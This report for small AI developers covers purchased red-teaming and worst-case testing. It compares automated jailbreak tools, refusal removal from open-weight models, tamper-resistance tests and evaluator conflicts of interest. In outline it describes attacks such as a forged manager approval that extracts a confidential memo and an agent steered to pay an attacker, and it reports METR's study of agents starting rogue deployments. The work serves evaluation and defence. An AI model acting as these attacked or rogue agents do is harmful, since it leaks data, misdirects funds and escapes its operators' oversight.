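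*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak for those two models below an estimated cost of $14,000. This wording is much more informative than "no jailbreaks found" because it includes how hard the testers looked. A small developer can ask for the same kind of statement in a commercial report.

Studies disagree about whether people find more than software does. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated search broke 69 per cent of a selected set of test scenarios, while human contestants collectively broke all of them. But there were more than 500 contestants, and no small developer can hire that many people. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports the opposite for another set of challenges, where attackers who used automation succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and those who worked by hand 47.6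 per cent. Only 3 to 5 per cent of the participants automated their attacks, though, and they may simply have been the most skilled. The models available to drive automated attacks have improved greatly since both studies, so any human advantage may have shrunk.

People are still useful for judging how serious a finding is, which a simple count of violations doesn't show. Oathout and colleagues explain that Scale's graders score what the user asked for separately from how much closer the answer brings the user to causing harm. For example, a working vulnerability scanner is rated medium severity if the user wanted to check their own code, but critical if the user named a target. The graders also score the conversation as a whole, because three harmless-looking answers can add up to a working weapon.

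### Whether two testers find the same flaws

The most direct way to learn what a test misses is to give the same system to a second tester. No published study seems to have done this with the human staff of rival red-teaming firms. The closest is *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares four automated tools.

Researchers at the National University of Singapore set up ten open-source applications built on AI agents, including a banking assistant and a coding agent. They wrote 46 scenarios, each with a specific goal for the attacker, such as leaking a customer's data. Four tools, Promptfoo, PyRIT, Dreadnode and DeepTeam, attempted every scenario three times. The researchers judged the results by checking what each application had done, not by using the tools' own verdicts.

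Three of the four tools succeeded in 25.4 per cent of their runs, and DeepTeam in 21.0 per cent. Together, the four tools broke 18 of the 46 scenarios at least once. Twelve were broken by all four tools, two by two tools each, and the remaining four by only one tool each, which was never DeepTeam. The two best tools each broke 15 scenarios, so a buyer of either would have missed three weaknesses that the others found.

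The overlap is high, but all four tools used GPT models to write their attacks, which may have made the attacks similar. The researchers also limited the tools to ten messages per conversation, or one attempt at hiding instructions in a document. Nobody knows how many of the 28 unbroken scenarios a better attacker would have broken. The study also covers applications, so results for bare models might differ. Zhou and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of scanners for conversational models, which found that the scanners did not reliably detect when their attacks had succeeded.

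The same tool can also give different results from one run to the next, so a buyer may miss a flaw that another run would find. Dreadnode's total score varied between 8.5 and 12.5 out of 46 over its three rounds. In one scenario, an ordinary employee tries to get a confidential memo about a merger from an office assistant. Promptfoo failed to get the memo all three times in the main comparison. In what appears to have been a separate run, the assistant refused at first, but handed over the memo in the fifth round after accepting an invented quotation giving a manager's approval.

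A count of successful attacks can also leave out near misses. In one attack on the banking assistant, the assistant chose the attacker as the recipient of a payment and asked the user to confirm the payment. The researchers recorded the attack as a failure because no money moved. The bank would surely want to know about it, which is another reason to ask a tester for the records of failed attempts.

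Automated attacks are cheap enough to repeat. Zhou and colleagues put the cost of model use at less than two cents per PyRIT run. A small developer should therefore run at least two free tools several times each, preferably with different attacking models, before it pays a person to look for what the tools missed.

A developer that can afford two human testers can use them to estimate how many flaws both have missed. It should hire them separately and not show the second tester the first one's report. Suppose the first tester finds ten flaws, the second finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second tester found four of the first tester's ten, or 40 per cent. If the second tester also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total (8 ÷ 0.4). Together the two found 14 different flaws, so both missed about six.

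Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. When applied to flaws, it assumes that each one is equally easy to find. But both testers will tend to find the obvious ones, so more than six probably remain.

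## Does a bought test cover what people do to published weights?

Most bought tests don't, because commercial testers usually examine the model as its developer trained it, not as users might alter it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) shows that a low score caused by refusals can mislead a buyer about what a model can do. The study was done at OpenAI before the company published gpt-oss-120b. On a test made up of long questions about creating biological threats, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply with harmful requests, search the web and answer biology questions. The copy scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20 per cent.

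Removing a model's refusals is cheap. In 2023 researchers did it to a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to make one because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can remove the refusals once and publish the result. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such text models already exist. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, puts their downloads in the millions, although Orr's company, Alice, sells AI safety services and benefits from alarm about these models.

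### A terrorism benchmark that included stripped models

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports a pilot that tested ordinary models alongside two stripped ones. The London nonprofit graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It sent single prompts in English, with no jailbreaks or follow-up questions. It judged the help in each response against what a competent person could find by searching the web, and about a third of the responses gave more help than that.

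The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses, they began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. A judge that read only the opening words would have reported a refusal rate of 72 per cent. Compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent when the testers described the same request as research instead of admitting a harmful purpose.

The two models with their refusals removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest, along with Anthropic's Claude. So an open-weight model can be as cautious as a closed one when people use it as published, but Falcon3's ranking doesn't show how a copy with its refusals removed would behave.

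The pilot included only two models with their refusals removed, with roughly 90 responses from each if the testers divided the prompts evenly. Removing refusals can also make a model less competent, so a developer needs to know how capable its model is afterward.

### How worst-case testing works

In worst-case testing, the tester removes a model's safeguards and measures what it can then do. The tester first trains a private copy of the model to stop refusing requests. Before testing the copy on dangerous tasks, the tester should check that it refuses almost nothing and still does well on ordinary tasks. Without that check, a low score on a dangerous task might only mean that the retraining damaged the model.

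The tester then gives the copy difficult tasks in areas such as biology and hacking, and compares its scores with those of other open-weight models. If people can already download an equally capable model, the new release probably adds little danger. Researchers call this added danger the release's marginal risk.

A more thorough test also trains the copy to do the dangerous tasks better, as a well-funded attacker might. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) supports this approach by recommending tests of "a reasonable range of ways" a malicious party could modify a model. The hard part is deciding how much skill and money to assume the attacker has.

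### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. The only limit they assumed was that the attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

They removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero with little effect on general ability. They then trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

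OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of its own closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

On OpenAI's main biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by only a small margin. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In its own tests, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that the altered model scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 on average.

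The hacking version improved very little. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as stopping too early. In simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what people could already download, but would not significantly advance the frontier.

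#### How convincing the comparison is

OpenAI didn't retrain the other open-weight models, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added. This strengthens its conclusion that the release added little.

A bigger weakness is that the comparison depends on what other companies have released. At first OpenAI mainly used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its baseline. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI cited them as evidence that gpt-oss didn't advance the state of the art. The same model would have looked like a larger advance a few weeks earlier.

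If every developer only has to show that its model is about as capable as the last one, small increases in capability can add up to a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering absolute risk too.

#### What the outside reviewers did

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. Their advice improved the study while it could still affect the release. Among other changes, OpenAI added a new test of laboratory troubleshooting and more training data on faulty procedures.

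But their role was limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account (METR, 2025). OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR reviewed the method and results but did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

METR also asked for clear criteria for a "High" rating. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them. Outsiders can see that the altered model scored below o3, but not how close either model came to those thresholds.

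#### What a small developer can copy

Few small developers could repeat the whole study. OpenAI used its own training system, specialist data and a new set of laboratory questions. It also recruited 12 scientists with PhDs to answer those questions so it could compare the model with experts.

Most of the improvement in biology came from the cheaper parts of the study, removing refusals and adding the web browser. A small developer that does both and skips the specialist training may get most of the benefit. But OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss very thoroughly, and a less thoroughly trained model might improve more with specialist training.

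Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, thinks a competent team could find out within a few weeks whether people can strip the safeguards from a large open release. That seems plausible, because OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss with only light tuning. Measuring how dangerous the stripped model is would probably take longer, especially if the team had to write new tests and recruit scientists.

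### What later releases have added

Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported this kind of retraining test before release. There is now at least one more, Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that the American AI company Thinking Machines published in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company describes training versions of Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on weapons and hacking tasks. It found that their performance remained comparable to that of existing open-weight models.

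Thinking Machines also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tested for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. But the company describes the testing of the stripped versions as its own separate study, so it seems to have run the most important test for an open-weight release itself. Its post and model card give no scores for those versions, so readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

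Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters. Meta compared it with three open-weight models and found it about as capable or less so. For example, it solved 10 of 40 professional hacking challenges, while the others solved 7 to 11. None of the four fully broke into any of the ten practice machines.

Meta didn't retrain the model to remove its refusals because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. This is a weak reason, because a user with no expertise can download a copy whose refusals an expert has already removed. Meta also noticed that models sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting a hacking task, possibly because of their safety training, so some of the low scores may understate what the models can do. Meta said it intended to add malicious retraining to future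 evaluations.

| Release | Refusals removed for testing? | Extra training in dangerous skills? | Who tested the altered model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Yes | OpenAI and SecureBio |
| Inkling | Yes | None reported | Thinking Machines |
| Code World Model | No | No | No altered model |

Governments have also begun testing some large models shortly before their weights come out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was already offering online and whose weights it planned to publish within days. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average. GLM-5.2, which the two agencies had considered the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June, reached step 11. A comparison from June could therefore have been out of date by August.

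### Tests of whether safeguards resist removal

Some researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove, and they measure success partly by how many training steps (small updates to the weights) an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues found that people who propose these defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples or more, whereas outside red teams have found that even the best defences withstand only several hundred steps. This is a good reason to have an outsider check any claim that a model is tamper-resistant.

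Even a defence that withstands thousands of training steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues note that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the harmful training data might be harder, but nobody knows by how much.

*TamperBench* (2026) offers a free toolkit for these tests and uses it to try nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. Earlier studies used different attacks and measures, so their results were hard to compare. A small developer with some experience of training models could use the toolkit to check whether a new safety method makes its model's refusals last longer under tampering.

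Removing dangerous material from the training data seems more promising, because an attacker can't reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that this is ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added later. But it doesn't always work. OpenAI cut the biology-related data for gpt-oss by about half compared with its closed model o4-mini, but the two models scored about the same on biology tests. Most small developers start from another company's weights, so their best option is to choose a model whose developer filtered the training data well.

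A tamper-resistance test measures how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards, not how much harm the model could do without them. A small developer should measure capability first, because if the model can't do anything dangerous without its safeguards, it matters much less how easily someone can remove them.

### Who sells worst-case testing

No seller seems to offer worst-case testing of a small open-weight model as a standard product or to publish a price for it, so a developer would have to ask for it specifically.

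SecureBio probably has the most relevant experience in biology, since it tested the altered gpt-oss with automated questions and manual red teaming. FAR.AI would be a sensible choice for a test that also covers hacking. Alice has tested stripped models for its own research. Tech Against Terrorism offers to help developers include its list of terrorist misuses in their tests before release. Any of them might be too busy for a small developer or charge more than it can afford, so the developer should ask for quotes months ahead.

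The work requires expertise in training models, in the dangerous subject and in making fair comparisons. Most security consultants have little experience of training models, but a small developer trains them for a living. The developer may therefore be better at making the stripped copy than the firm it hires, and can then pay outsiders to check and test it.

For the ten-person company with an eight-billion-parameter model, the computing needed to remove the refusals might cost less than $200. Five days of a consultant's time at £1,600 a day would cost about $10,400. This would fit within the $25,000 budget described earlier if the consultant spent five of the eleven days testing the copy without refusals. That seems worthwhile, because another week of jailbreaks would mostly reveal more about refusals that users can remove anyway. The company should first check that the consultant has experience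 testing models for dangerous capabilities.

A company that can afford an expert panel should also give it the copy with refusals removed. The experts cost the same either way, and they won't waste time trying to get past refusals.

The company should keep the stripped copy on machines it controls, limit who can use it and delete it after the test. OpenAI didn't publish its altered weights. The contract should also specify who may see the model's dangerous answers, which could be harmful even if the company never releases the stripped copy.

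### When a small model adds nothing dangerous

Many small developers will reasonably reply that their models are too weak to be dangerous, even without refusals. Tse and colleagues accept lighter testing for models well below the frontier, and an eight-billion-parameter chat model is usually well below it. Developers still need some evidence, but they can get it quite cheaply.

As with refusal scores, the best comparison is usually with the model the developer started from. The ten-person company could strip the safeguards from both models in the same way, give them the same tools, and ask them the same questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. If the company's version does no better, it adds little to what people can already download.

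If the company trained its model from scratch, it should compare the model with others that are about as easy to run. Comparing a laptop-sized model only with Inkling would be misleading. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a minimum of 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, even for the compressed version, so a small model that could do the same dangerous things would put them within reach of many more people.

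The test also needs enough questions. If two models each get about half of n questions right, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ n)

With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the two models could tie even if the stripped one were substantially more capable. With 1,000 questions, the margin falls to about 4.4 points. If the company's stripped model scored 49 per cent on the longer test and the original scored 48 per cent, the company could say that the stripped model was probably no more than about five and a half points better on that test. The real margin may be smaller because both models answer the same questions.

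The company should decide before the test how large a difference would make it delay the release. Otherwise it will be tempted to call any result acceptable. It should also look at each model's score as well as the difference, because a model that is only slightly more dangerous than a dangerous starting model is still dangerous. A score near chance on a multiple-choice test is much more reassuring than a tie between two models that both do well.

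Some of the tests should let the model search the web or read documents. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had learned little about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. Testing such a model without outside sources would make it look safer than it is.

A specialised model's size is a poor guide to its risk. A university group might train a fairly small model on genetic sequences, and general chatbot questions would reveal very little about it. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests for these models that includes retraining them to recover dangerous abilities that data filtering was supposed to prevent. The group should use such tests and consult a biosecurity specialist before publishing the weights.

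## Who pays the tester, and does it bend the result?

The developer usually pays, and a tester that wants another contract has a reason to please the developer. Other arrangements create different conflicts. There is little direct evidence that these conflicts have changed published results, partly because few people have been able to check. A small developer can substantially reduce the problem through its contract with the tester. Publishing the weights also helps, because outsiders can then repeat the test.

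### Developers that choose and pay

In an issuer-pays arrangement, the party under assessment chooses and pays its assessor. The best-known failure came before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to grade securities built from mortgages. As Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a bank that didn't get the top AAA rating from one agency would go to another that would give it. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

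Something similar can happen with red teaming even if every tester is honest. Suppose the ten-person company from the earlier example hires three firms, and they report attack success rates of 6, 11 and 19 per cent. The rates differ because the firms used different judges and tried each request a different number of times. If the company publishes only the 6 per cent, it misleads readers. The firm with the least demanding method also gets the publicity, and probably more customers.

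The credit-rating comparison is weaker when a company only wants to find flaws and fix them. A developer that can't recall its weights should want bad news before release, whereas a bank had little use for bad news about its securities. The tester may then feel pressure to exaggerate flaws instead, because a long list of alarming findings makes its fee look like good value. A company that might later publish the results should therefore negotiate the contract with outside readers in mind.

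### Testers that also sell the fix

A firm that sells both tests and remedies earns more when it finds problems. Nuvrix's two-week engagement, for example, ends with a proposal for a continuing retainer, and the study that Ubicloud commissioned recommended guardrails of a kind its sponsors would benefit from selling. Nonprofits and research groups can have this conflict too. Apollo Research promotes its monitoring product, Watcher, at the top of the page announcing an assessment of OpenAI's models. Part of that assessment concerns whether OpenAI could detect a model trying to subvert its safeguards. Apollo shows no sign of trying to sell Watcher to OpenAI, but poor detection results could make such a product more attractive to other companies.

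The US Congress addressed this conflict in financial auditing with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule barring AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

A strict ban would be hard on small developers, because the person who broke a model often has the best idea how to fix it. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to accept written advice covered by the testing fee, retrain the model in-house and buy any recommended product from someone other than the tester.

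### Owners and would-be owners

OpenAI has bought Promptfoo, so it could in principle learn about flaws in a rival's model before its release, or neglect the attacks that embarrass its own models. There is no evidence that it has done either. A developer can inspect Promptfoo's open-source code and run the tool on its own machines, but should check whether the tool sends prompts or results to anyone else's servers.

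Takeover talks can create a conflict of interest even if no sale follows. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of four organisations that OpenAI chose in November 2026 to assess its models from inside. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks the assessment looks a lot like contract work, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings. Goodfire does plan to publish some of what it learns.

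### AILuminate's sponsors

MLCommons offered AILuminate's sponsors a place in the first public results, but it doesn't explain in the benchmark's FAQ whether they had to decide before the test or could see their grades first. If they had to agree before the test, the offer only gave them extra publicity. But sponsors who saw poor grades first could stay out, and the published table would then make sponsors as a group look better than they were.

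MLCommons responds to the concern that AI companies' employees help design its tests. It points out that its directors and officers have a legal duty to the organisation, that it develops the tests through an open process and that several outside suppliers wrote the prompts. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive" for anyone to cheat, and plans to analyse the results for fairness.

The open process and the outside suppliers are probably the best safeguards, because they make it hard for one company to slip in prompts that favour its own model. The legal duty is weaker protection, since the directors owe it to an organisation that collects dues from AI companies. The point about incentives seems optimistic, because a company bidding for a large contract may care more about its current grade than about the benchmark's long-term reputation.

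### Nonprofits, donors and access

A nonprofit that charges nothing may still depend on AI companies or their staff. Transluce discloses that Anthropic employees gave 32 per cent of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees another 6 per cent, all from their personal holdings. The donations came without restrictions, the companies themselves gave nothing, and Transluce refuses any money that would give a funder editorial control. But many of these donors presumably own shares in the companies Transluce evaluates, and losing more than a third of its income would hurt Transluce.

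METR has a stricter rule against accepting donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Private donors and the UK's AISI support it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Its conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

METR relies on AI companies for free use of their models and for access to unreleased ones. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls for as long as the grant lasts, but treats free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

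Friendships can also bias the result. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with similar ties would probably have to step aside, and concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. That conclusion seems too strong, because an evaluator with friends at a company can still find and publish something damaging. But the ties are a good reason for readers to want the evidence as well as the verdict. A university group could easily have the same problem if it asks former colleagues to test its model.

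### A map of the money

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations, cited in 75 system cards, to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. The developers ran 68 per cent themselves. Other organisations ran about 166, a little over two per system card.

The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some developers fund evaluators that help assess them. Much of the money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be by chance. If one large donor lost interest in a risk, several companies could lose their outside tests for it at once.

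The map shows exposure to conflicts of interest, but not whether any findings were biased. It relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some connections. It also covers frontier developers, whereas a small developer that buys a test from a consultant may have a simpler and more obvious conflict than any on the map.

### Evidence of actual influence

The best evidence comes from METR itself. In February and March 2026 it investigated whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relationships with the companies affected how it designed the project and some of its later decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out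 an unflattering claim if the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

So the relationships affected the report, even though no company paid for it. They probably had little effect on METR's main conclusion, because it can't have pleased any of the four companies. METR found that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not very robust ones. The missing comparisons may matter more, because without them readers might not have been able to tell if one company monitored its agents much less carefully than the others.

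Nvidia's model scored poorly in tests by its partner Gray Swan, which is some evidence against bias, but a few cases can't show how common bias is. A better study would give the same models to two groups of testers, one paid by the developers and the other by an independent fund, and compare their findings. Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI red teaming. Until someone does, a buyer should treat a conflict of interest as a reason to check a result more carefully, not as proof that it is wrong.

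### What the contract decides

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The agreements that followed differ in important details. The table compares two of them with METR's earlier project.

| Agreement | What the company controls | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR with four companies, February 2026 | Redaction of its own non-public information; the right to withdraw silently | A report that the companies don't have to approve |
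| Transluce with OpenAI, November 2026 | Approval of Transluce's staff; requests for more access; redaction of non-public information | Findings on released models, and an account of which requests OpenAI declined |
| Apollo Research with OpenAI, November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information; confirmation of what employees say | Two reports, with an explanation of how any redactions affect the conclusions |

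These terms can decide whether the public learns about a problem. Suppose Transluce finds that a model OpenAI uses only internally deceives its users in one test out of eight. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. It would instead report the finding to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company and receives an unredacted version of everything.

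Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo over lunch that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may redact evidence because it is confidential, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

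Both organisations work under restrictions, and the agreements have drawn criticism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions when it let a six-person METR team into its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

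On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assessment, which might leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the team's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal. This contract term is valuable because, without it, readers might have taken a vague final report as reassurance.

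OpenAI has good reasons for some of its restrictions, since it has trade secrets to protect and an attacker could exploit a flaw that an evaluator published too early. The company's principles give developers time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that its arrangements also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

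A small open-weight developer has little to redact apart from dangerous answers, personal data and perhaps some details of its training. The release date is also a natural deadline for fixing problems, because the tester can publish that day.

### Why published weights help

Anyone who doubts a test of an open-weight model can download the model and repeat the test. METR has long done independent work of this kind. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, three marked "No company involvement". All three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish weights. Independent tests of closed models are harder to repeat because the developer can change or withdraw the model.

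For example, suppose a paid tester reports that the ten-person company's model gave harmful answers to 40 of 1,000 prompts, or 4 per cent. After release, a university group draws 500 new prompts from the same source and gets harmful answers to 45, or 9 per cent. The margin of error on the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts. The result is about 2.8 percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain a five-point gap. The paid tester might have chosen easier prompts, or the university's judge might be stricter. The group can find out by running its judge on the first tester's records, if the company has published them.

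Such checks come too late to affect the release, and they may never happen for an obscure model, in which case the paid tester has little fear of embarrassment. The company could make checks more likely by publishing the code, settings and harmless prompts along with the weights, and by inviting a university class to use them. It could share the dangerous prompts privately with researchers it trusts.

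### The AEF-1 conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to a summary by Adan and colleagues, evaluators must at least be able to send the model any questions they like, and ideally have access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore unexpected results, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. They must publish a conflict-of-interest policy, and no one may work on evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own its shares.

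A small developer that hands over a private copy of its model can meet the access conditions fairly cheaply. One rented graphics processor is enough to run an eight-billion-parameter model, and at an assumed $3 an hour, two weeks of continuous use would cost about $1,000. The time required is probably a larger burden than the money. A company with six weeks until release may have to give two of them to the evaluator and keep another two for retraining. It must also accept that it won't control the final report.

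AEF-1 doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly bar the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also points out that an evaluator may go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

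These are sensible objections, and a small buyer can deal with several of them by asking more questions. It probably can't do much about the tester's hope of repeat business, except perhaps use a different tester for its next model.

### A shared fund that assigns testers

Kalkar and colleagues propose a more thorough fix, in which companies still pay for evaluations but don't choose the evaluator. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed fund would collect fees from companies and invite qualified evaluators to submit plans. A committee would first check that each plan was technically sound, then compare prices. The company could object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

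The fund would pay for completed stages of work, such as gathering the data and delivering the final assessment. Evaluators would get no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures, which guards against both leniency and exaggeration. The fund would also reserve money for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. Parts of this scheme have precedents, such as the fees that drug companies in the United States pay to support the government's review of their clinical trials.

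The proposal doesn't list prices, but fees would follow a sliding scale. Suppose a test costs $25,000. If the fund asked small companies for a tenth of the cost, the ten-person company would pay $2,500, and larger companies would cover the rest. If it charged the full cost plus 10 per cent for administration, the company would pay $27,500. A small developer has reason to support the proposal only if the sliding scale cuts its fee substantially.

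Kalkar and colleagues want each evaluation to cover a specific use of a model, such as a tutoring service for schools, and they want a new evaluation when the model changes. A developer that only publishes the weights of a general chat model, with no product around it, might not fit the scheme. The fund would also need new legislation, and several of the bodies that would run it don't exist yet.

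Small developers could try a voluntary version sooner. Ten companies could each give $25,000 to a university, which would assign a tester to each of their models and publish all ten reports. Each company would give up its choice of tester in exchange for a more credible result. The university might want a fee, but even 10 per cent would add only $2,500 per company. The companies would have to pay before testing began, so none could drop out after seeing a bad result.

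### Licences for evaluators

Some American states have begun to decide who counts as an independent evaluator. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want the designation must have it by 2028, but developers don't have to hire designated organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

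Connecticut passed HB 5222 in May 2026. The law's pilot programme lets the state choose up to five organisations to assess AI systems against state standards. Taking part is voluntary, and a passing result can help a company somewhat as evidence in civil lawsuits. Because the programme covers systems, it may be more useful to a company with a product than to a group that releases only weights.

A licence would help a small buyer avoid incompetent testers. It wouldn't stop payment from influencing the result, because the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities were also designated by the government. Licensed testers may also charge more, and they may lack skill in kinds of work their licence doesn't cover.

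Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to following the AI Act, developers need independent outside evaluators only for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 7 × 10²³, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. Most small developers therefore don't need an outside evaluator under the Code. A developer above the threshold can go without one if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified.

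### Clauses to insist on

A small buyer can get many of the benefits of these reforms by writing them into an ordinary contract:

- The tester receives a fixed fee in stages, and the amount doesn't depend on what it finds.
- Both sides agree on a written test plan before work starts. The plan identifies the exact model file, any filters and any copy with its refusals removed. The final report lists all later changes to the plan.
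- The tester hands over a record of every attempt, including failures, along with the settings, the judge's instructions and the hours spent on manual attacks.
- The tester may publish its report when the weights come out, or after an agreed period if the company cancels the release. The company may correct factual errors and remove dangerous details or personal data, but not unfavourable findings.
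- The report states what the company removed or refused to provide, and how this affects the conclusions.
- If the company ends the test early, the tester may disclose that it did.
- The tester discloses its owners, major investors and AI-company customers, as well as any job offers or takeover talks in the past year. It promises not to share the model or its flaws with any of them before release.
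- The tester doesn't sell the company a product to fix the flaws it finds. Written advice is part of the fee.
- If the company publishes any result from the test, it publishes the full report.

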